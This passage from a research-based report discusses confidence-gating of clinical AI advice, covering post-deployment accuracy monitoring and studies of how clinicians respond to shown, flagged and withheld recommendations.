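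The paper's evidence for this comes from film ratings. A program predicted how viewers would rate films, and its confidence depended on how many ratings it already had for the viewer and the film. For new viewers, withholding more of the least confident predictions steadily reduced the typical error, from 1.057 with none withheld to 1.012 with a quarter withheld. For ratings made later in time, when tastes had changed, withholding the least confident 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035, which was worse than using no gate.

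Refitting the cut-off to recent ratings did not solve the problem. A new cut-off can't improve how the cases are ranked. The paper reports a slightly higher average error with refitting (1.032) than without it (1.028), but the whole difference comes from the first block of ratings, which had no earlier block to learn from. In the other three blocks, refitting made almost no difference.

Measuring doubt by how much five versions of the program disagreed helped more. Withholding a quarter of the predictions on this basis reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001. A score based on how recent the ratings were also did better than one based on how many there were. The clinical equivalent would be to give the model this year's resistance data, or to lower its score when that data is missing.

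These differences are all small, and the paper acknowledges that its evidence about drift comes mainly from this one dataset. It did not test drift on the hospital records. The distribution of care pathways in MIMIC-IV had a correlation of only 0.16 with that in a set of synthetic insurance claims, which the paper gives as a reason for caution about moving its clinical gate elsewhere.

Before using a gate, a hospital should sort marked local cases into score bands and check that accuracy rises from each band to the next, which takes little work. If accuracy doesn't rise, the hospital should either merge the bands concerned and not act on them, or find a better score. A small dip in a band with few cases may be due to chance, so the hospital should mark more cases from that band before changing anything.

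### Monitoring after launch

A certificate covers patients like those in the test, and the hospital's patients, guidelines and software will all change. Khanmohammadi and colleagues state that after such a change a site must mark new cases and certify the cut-off again. To notice the change in the first place, a hospital could follow this procedure:

1. Log every recommendation, including suppressed ones, with its score, tier, specialty and site. Record the exact model version, prompt, temperature and retrieval settings, what the clinician did, and any later result that bears on the advice, such as a culture showing resistance.
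2. Each week, compare the share of recommendations in each tier with the shares in the original test.
3. Each month, draw a random sample from all three tiers and have specialists mark it without seeing the scores or tiers.
4. After any change to the model, prompt or retrieval settings, repeat the full test. Until the new set-up passes, flag everything that the gate would have shown.

The weekly comparison needs no specialists, so it is the quickest way to notice a problem. If the share of recommendations shown jumped from the worked example's 60% to 75% in the week of a software update, the scores would almost certainly have changed. But a steady share does not prove that accuracy is steady. In the resistance example, the advice would get worse while the scores stayed the same.

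The monthly sample can detect that kind of change. If specialists mark 60 shown recommendations a month and the error rate stays at the original 8.3%, they would expect five errors, and would find ten or more in only about one month in 40. It is therefore reasonable to set an alarm at ten errors. If the true error rate doubled, the alarm would go off in slightly more than half of all months, so the hospital would typically notice within two months. A smaller increase would take longer to find, and the hospital could look for it by combining the results from several months.

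The hospital can also compare the specialists' marks on the flagged sample with what the clinicians did, to estimate the share of flagged errors that clinicians miss, an input to the cost calculation. Clinicians' actions can't replace the specialists' marks, because a clinician who follows wrong advice leaves the same kind of record as one who follows correct advice.

The sample of suppressed recommendations shows whether the gate should still withhold them. In the worked example, about 12 of the 40 sampled recommendations (30%) would be correct. With the invented costs from the previous section, suppression makes sense only while fewer than about 56% are correct. If specialists marked 30 of the 40 (75%) correct, perhaps because a new model version was better but gave lower scores, the gate would be withholding mostly correct advice.

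To repeat the test, the hospital can run the new version in the background on cases it has already marked. The specialists then need to mark only the recommendations that changed. Some of the cases should be recent, because old cases no longer represent the current patients. If the team tries ten prompts on the same cases and keeps the best one, that prompt's score on those cases will overstate its performance, so the team should run the final test on different cases.

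This testing depends on knowing when the model has changed. A hospital that buys access to a commercial model should therefore ask the supplier for a fixed version and enough notice to repeat the test before that version is withdrawn.

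## How clinicians respond to shown, flagged and withheld advice

The value of a gate depends on what clinicians do with its output. They may follow unflagged advice without checking it, reject good advice because it has a flag, or take a missing recommendation as a sign that nothing is wrong. Researchers have studied all three reactions, though some studies used puzzles instead of patients and others used software that was not a language model.

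### Shown advice and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, tested how much it affects physicians who use a language model. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for one group, which scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group with error-free suggestions.

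That drop may reflect bad information as much as automation bias. A physician who read the same mistake in a textbook might also have scored lower. To separate the two explanations, a trial would need another group that received the same errors from a human colleague. If physicians trusted the colleague just as much, warning them about AI in particular would not address the problem, and they would need help finding the errors.

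Radiologists show a larger effect, though in an artificial setting. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so part of the difference may be the help that readers got from correct suggestions.

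The ten correct suggestions resemble what a clinician sees from a successful show tier. In the worked example, 92% of the shown recommendations are correct, so a clinician's first ten would all be correct about 42% of the time, and such a run is enough to build the same kind of trust.

Wrong advice also changes treatment in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, a review for infectious-disease specialists, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Clinicians caught the other three-quarters of the errors, which suggests that the cost calculation was too pessimistic in assuming that they act on every unflagged error. But doctors can check a computer's reading of an electrocardiogram against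 the tracing, and according to another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to software more when its output is harder to check.

### Flags in a trial with physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint by Qazi and colleagues, also tests whether a warning helps. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

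Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the flagged group 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence that a flag can help physicians who use a language model, although the interval includes effects too small to matter much.

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the gain could come from either one. Deliberate errors may also be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. If ChatGPT gets an unusual case wrong, the three raters may make the same error and give its answer a green light. A hospital that wanted to copy the display would first have to test how well the ratings identify its own model's errors.

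### When the flag is on good advice

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the effect of a correct flag from that of a false one. Their non-clinical experiment used recordings of a puzzle in which a person described a piece and an AI picked one and placed it. Only the AI could see the available pieces. The 210 participants, all UK adults, read the exchange from the describer's side. After each move they chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction.

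The AI placed the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions of its messages. The table shows the shares of right and wrong moves that participants accepted.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with an exact description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
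| Description, with hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. In the third row, the researchers used the answer key to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%.

A real system does not know which of its recommendations are wrong. In the fourth row, the hedges appeared wherever the AI's probabilities were widely spread over the pieces, which meant 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% on the wrong moves, which could be due to chance, and from 87% to 49% on the right ones. Poelitz and colleagues did not test the second drop separately for statistical significance, and it comes from few moves, but it is more than twice as large as the first.

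These hedges were close to random. With 64% of moves wrong, random flags would fall on wrong moves 64% of the time, and these did so 69% of the time. The AI's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5 on the moves in the study. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a nearly useless flag. The score in the worked example is much better, with an AUROC of about 0.80.

Even so, most flags in the worked example fall on correct advice, because correct advice is far more common there. If clinicians reacted as the participants did, the flags would stop them from accepting about 17 of the 104 flagged errors and about 80 of the 216 flagged correct recommendations. With the invented loss values from the earlier calculation, flagging would then have a lower expected loss than plain display only for advice less than 35% likely to be right, and a lower expected loss than suppression only for advice more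 than 76% likely to be right. No recommendation meets both conditions, so the flag tier would have no use.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a clinic. Participants who did not accept a move had often only asked for an explanation or a clearer instruction. The clinical equivalent is a clinician who looks up the kidney result and then prescribes the drug. The harm from hesitation depends on what clinicians do next, so a hospital should record whether they check flagged advice or drop it without checking.

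Flags may also affect how people treat unflagged advice. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. This could easily be chance, but a rise is what one would expect if people take a missing warning as reassurance.

### Alert fatigue

Participants in an experiment see a few dozen flags at most, while clinicians may see them every day for years. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings with little thought after seeing too many, especially when most were unnecessary.

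Drug-safety alerts in prescribing software provide the longest record of how clinicians respond to computerized advice. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of these overrides were sound, because an alert about a mild interaction may not apply to the patient. A high override rate shows that most alerts did not change the prescription, but finding out how many should have requires reviewing individual cases.

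*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance. A gate should therefore not flag the same antibiotic every time someone opens the record.

In the worked example, a clinician who sees 20 recommendations a day gets about six flags, two of which mark real errors. If the clinician dismissed 90% of flags regardless of whether they were justified, they would miss 90% of the flagged errors. With the example's invented costs, flagging stops being worthwhile when the dismissal rate exceeds 82.5%. The rate could be much lower in the first week than a year later, so the hospital has to keep measuring it.

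Bad alerts can cause errors as well as fatigue. *Black Box Warning* also cites a study in which wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors because some clinicians followed them. A wrong flag on a good antibiotic could likewise lead a doctor to replace it with a worse one.

### What happened when the software withheld a prediction

Developers usually estimate the effect of suppressing advice by assuming that clinicians then decide as they would without any software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Nearly all practised hospital medicine. About three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

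The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Doctors normally treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics and COPD with steroids. Some patients have more than one of these conditions, and some have none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the true causes.

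Each clinician treated nine patients in an online survey, the first three without AI. For the other six, a conventional machine-learning model gave each of the three diagnoses a score from 0 to 100, based on the chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographics. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that were likely to mislead.

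The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which of the model's 135 predictions to withhold. The 28 they withheld were right only about 10% of the time on average. No real gate could be this accurate, but this method let them study the effect of withholding separately from the quality of the gate. The table gives the results for those 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
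|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, when the patient did not have the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, when the patient had it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing clinicians the misleading scores led to more unnecessary treatments and more missed ones. Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level, but clinicians still missed treatments in 42% of the patients who needed them, compared with 31% when there was no AI. The 42% rate was no higher than when the misleading scores were shown.

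The accuracy of 55% was not significantly different from the 62% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested each group against the no-AI cases but not against the other group, so the five-point advantage of withholding over showing is suggestive at best. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or boredom later in the survey could have contributed to the missed treatments, which rose by about the same amount in both groups.

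Withholding the score may increase missed treatments less among clinicians who have used decision-support tools before. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a clinical decision-support tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the score was withheld. Among the 78 who had, missed treatments rose from 35% to 37%. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so familiarity with such tools may not be the reason. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI).

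If the result holds for language models, it lowers the suppress cut-off from 0.563 to 0.425. The earlier calculation valued the right antibiotic at 100, so if clinicians are 11 percentage points less likely to give a needed treatment after a suppression, the average loss is 11, which is entered as the extra loss W. With the lower cut-off, the gate would flag the 120 recommendations scored between 0.50 and 0.70 instead of withholding them. This is a rough estimate, since it takes the 11 points at face value and assumes that every patient needs treatment.

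### Why a withheld prediction can look like a negative one

Suppose the screen gives heart failure a score of 85 and COPD a score of 20, and defers on pneumonia. A busy clinician may take heart failure as the answer and read the blank beside pneumonia as "nothing found". Jabbour and colleagues suggest this explanation and a second one, availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind more easily. The visible score keeps heart failure in mind, while pneumonia has no score to draw attention to it.

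The researchers had tried to prevent the first mistake. Clinicians in the withholding group could not see any scores until they had correctly answered that a deferral meant the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". If they still read the message as a negative finding, explaining it in a training manual is unlikely to prevent the mistake.

However, the results only partly fit this explanation. Clinicians who took a deferral to mean "no pneumonia" would give fewer antibiotics to everyone, so unnecessary treatment should have fallen below its level without AI. It barely changed, at 41% compared with 40% without AI. The estimates are imprecise, and unnecessary diagnoses fell slightly, so the explanation could still be right. But the deferral may instead have distracted clinicians or made them less sure of themselves.

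With a real confidence gate, clinicians have some reason to treat a deferral as information about the case. A textbook pneumonia would probably have received a high score, so a deferral suggests that the picture is less clear. The error is to conclude that pneumonia is therefore unlikely, and a clinician could make it even if the gate worked perfectly.

Hiding one prediction among several may be worse than hiding them all. In a wildlife-conservation task that Jabbour and colleagues cite, people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong predictions. A hospital could do the same by withholding all three predictions whenever one is doubtful. But among the 23 patients with a withheld prediction, this would have hidden 41 other predictions, most of them correct, along with the 28 misleading ones.

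### Announced and silent withholding

Jabbour and colleagues tested only cases where clinicians were told that advice was being withheld. A system could instead leave the space empty with no message, and the effect would probably depend on what clinicians expect to see there.

Clinicians would have little reason to draw conclusions from missing advice if the software offers it for only one patient in ten, because its absence is normal. If the software offers advice for nine patients in ten, they will notice when it is missing, but they will not know whether the program failed, had nothing to suggest or withheld its advice. When software mainly points out problems, as AI Consult does, clinicians would take the absence of a message as approval.

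Withholding advice silently is most dangerous when the model's output is a list. If the gate removes pneumonia from a list of possible causes, the remaining list looks complete, so the clinician has even less reason to consider pneumonia than after a deferral message that names it. For lists, telling the clinician that advice was withheld therefore seems safer, despite the missed treatments in the experiment.

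For a single recommendation, such as which antibiotic to prescribe, it is harder to choose between announcing that advice was withheld and withholding it silently. An announcement lets the clinician ask a colleague and lets the hospital measure how often withholding hinders clinicians, but it also interrupts their work. A trial could settle the choice by assigning clinicians to no AI, announced withholding or silent withholding, in random order. It would need to count missed treatments as well as overall accuracy, because accuracy alone would have hidden the most worrying part of the result in respiratory failure.

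A better message may also help. "No recommendation. Pneumonia has not been ruled out" says explicitly what the deferral left for clinicians to remember.

### A percentage, a word, a reason or a track record

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared displaying an AI's predicted probability with displaying a written explanation from a language model, using visual-pattern puzzles. Participants who saw the probability recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 16.2% for those who saw an explanation, but they also agreed with fewer of its correct predictions (75.8% compared with 84.2%). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. Accuracy rose from 24.6% when participants worked alone to between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI, and nearly all of that improvement came from having the AI's prediction.

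More generally, showing a percentage may not improve decisions even when people respond to it sensibly. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people relied on an AI more when its displayed confidence was high, but their decisions did not improve because they also struggled with the cases where its confidence was low. A warning on a difficult antibiotic choice helps only if the clinician, or someone the clinician can ask, knows more than the model about that choice.

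Words are easier to take in than numbers, but their effect depends on the phrasing. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had members of the public answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted the system less and agreed with it less often. According to the paper's abstract, participants' answers also became more accurate, but Poelitz and colleagues summarise the study as finding no gain in accuracy. Clinicians know more than the public about these questions, so they might react differently.

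Readers are usually more confident in a model's answer than the model's own probabilities justify. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) measured this gap and found that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right. This supports having the gate choose the wording from a tested score rather than leaving it to the model, whose unprompted hedges barely predict its errors.

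The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed, even among clinicians. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists received advice from GPT-4, with its mistakes left in. The trade report *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, and a step-by-step rationale. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step rationale were the most accurate, while the list of five increased the risk of following a wrong suggestion.

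Digital Health Insights reports a study in which primary care physicians and members of the public judged pictures of skin lesions. AI explanations could do more harm than good, particularly for the public, who were easily swayed when the AI sounded sure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

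One possible difference is whether the reader can check the reason against something. A radiologist can check the image for the shadow that the rationale mentions. In the puzzle experiment, the exact description of the chosen piece contained no hint of doubt, but participants could compare it with what they had asked for. The description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and left acceptance of right ones unchanged. For an antibiotic, the equivalent would be "assumes normal kidney function; no result in the record". A fluent paragraph on why nitrofurantoin suits bladder infections would read just as well for a patient who should not take it.

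The last option is to show the model's track record. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study in which 272 participants used an AI with different kinds of information about its performance. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had performed on earlier cases like the current one, and this helped most when the AI was confident but wrong. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. Participants did not report understanding the system any better, so asking clinicians whether they find a display clear may not identify the one that improves their decisions.

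The paper draws lessons for physicians, but its study appears to be the one in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), where participants predicted people's incomes. It is therefore unclear whether the result applies to clinicians. Still, it raises doubts about the benchmark figure in the physicians' traffic-light trial, which is also a measure of overall accuracy. The case-specific traffic light may have produced most of the trial's effect.

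In the worked example, the shown recommendations for rare and common cases have the same mean score, but the rare ones are right 79% of the time and the common ones 96%. A note such as "Specialists judged 118 of 150 recommendations for similar patients correct" would show clinicians the lower accuracy on rare cases, which they can't see from the score. The hospital could take these counts from the cases it marked for calibration, provided each group is large enough, since a count from only five similar cases would mostly reflect chance.

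### Display choices for each tier

The table lists the choices that this evidence favours. A "no" in the last column means that the supporting experiment did not involve clinicians.

| Tier | Display choice | Reason | Tested with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show | State the patient facts behind the advice, including any that are missing | Checkable descriptions helped people reject wrong moves without rejecting right ones | No, though step-by-step reasons helped radiologists |
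| Show | Give accuracy on similar past cases, not overall accuracy | Only the local figure improved decisions | No |
| Flag | Use a case-specific rating with a traffic light | Diagnostic reasoning scores rose by 7.6 points | Yes, together with a benchmark figure |
| Flag | Use flags only if the score has been shown to separate right advice from wrong | Near-random hedges mostly put people off right moves | No |
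| Flag | Limit how many flags appear per visit, and do not repeat them | Acceptance fell with each extra reminder | Yes, with reminders in health records |
| Suppress | Say that the condition still needs assessment | Missed treatments stayed high after a plain deferral message | The plain message only |
| Suppress | Do not silently remove one item from a list | The shortened list looks complete | No, this is an inference |
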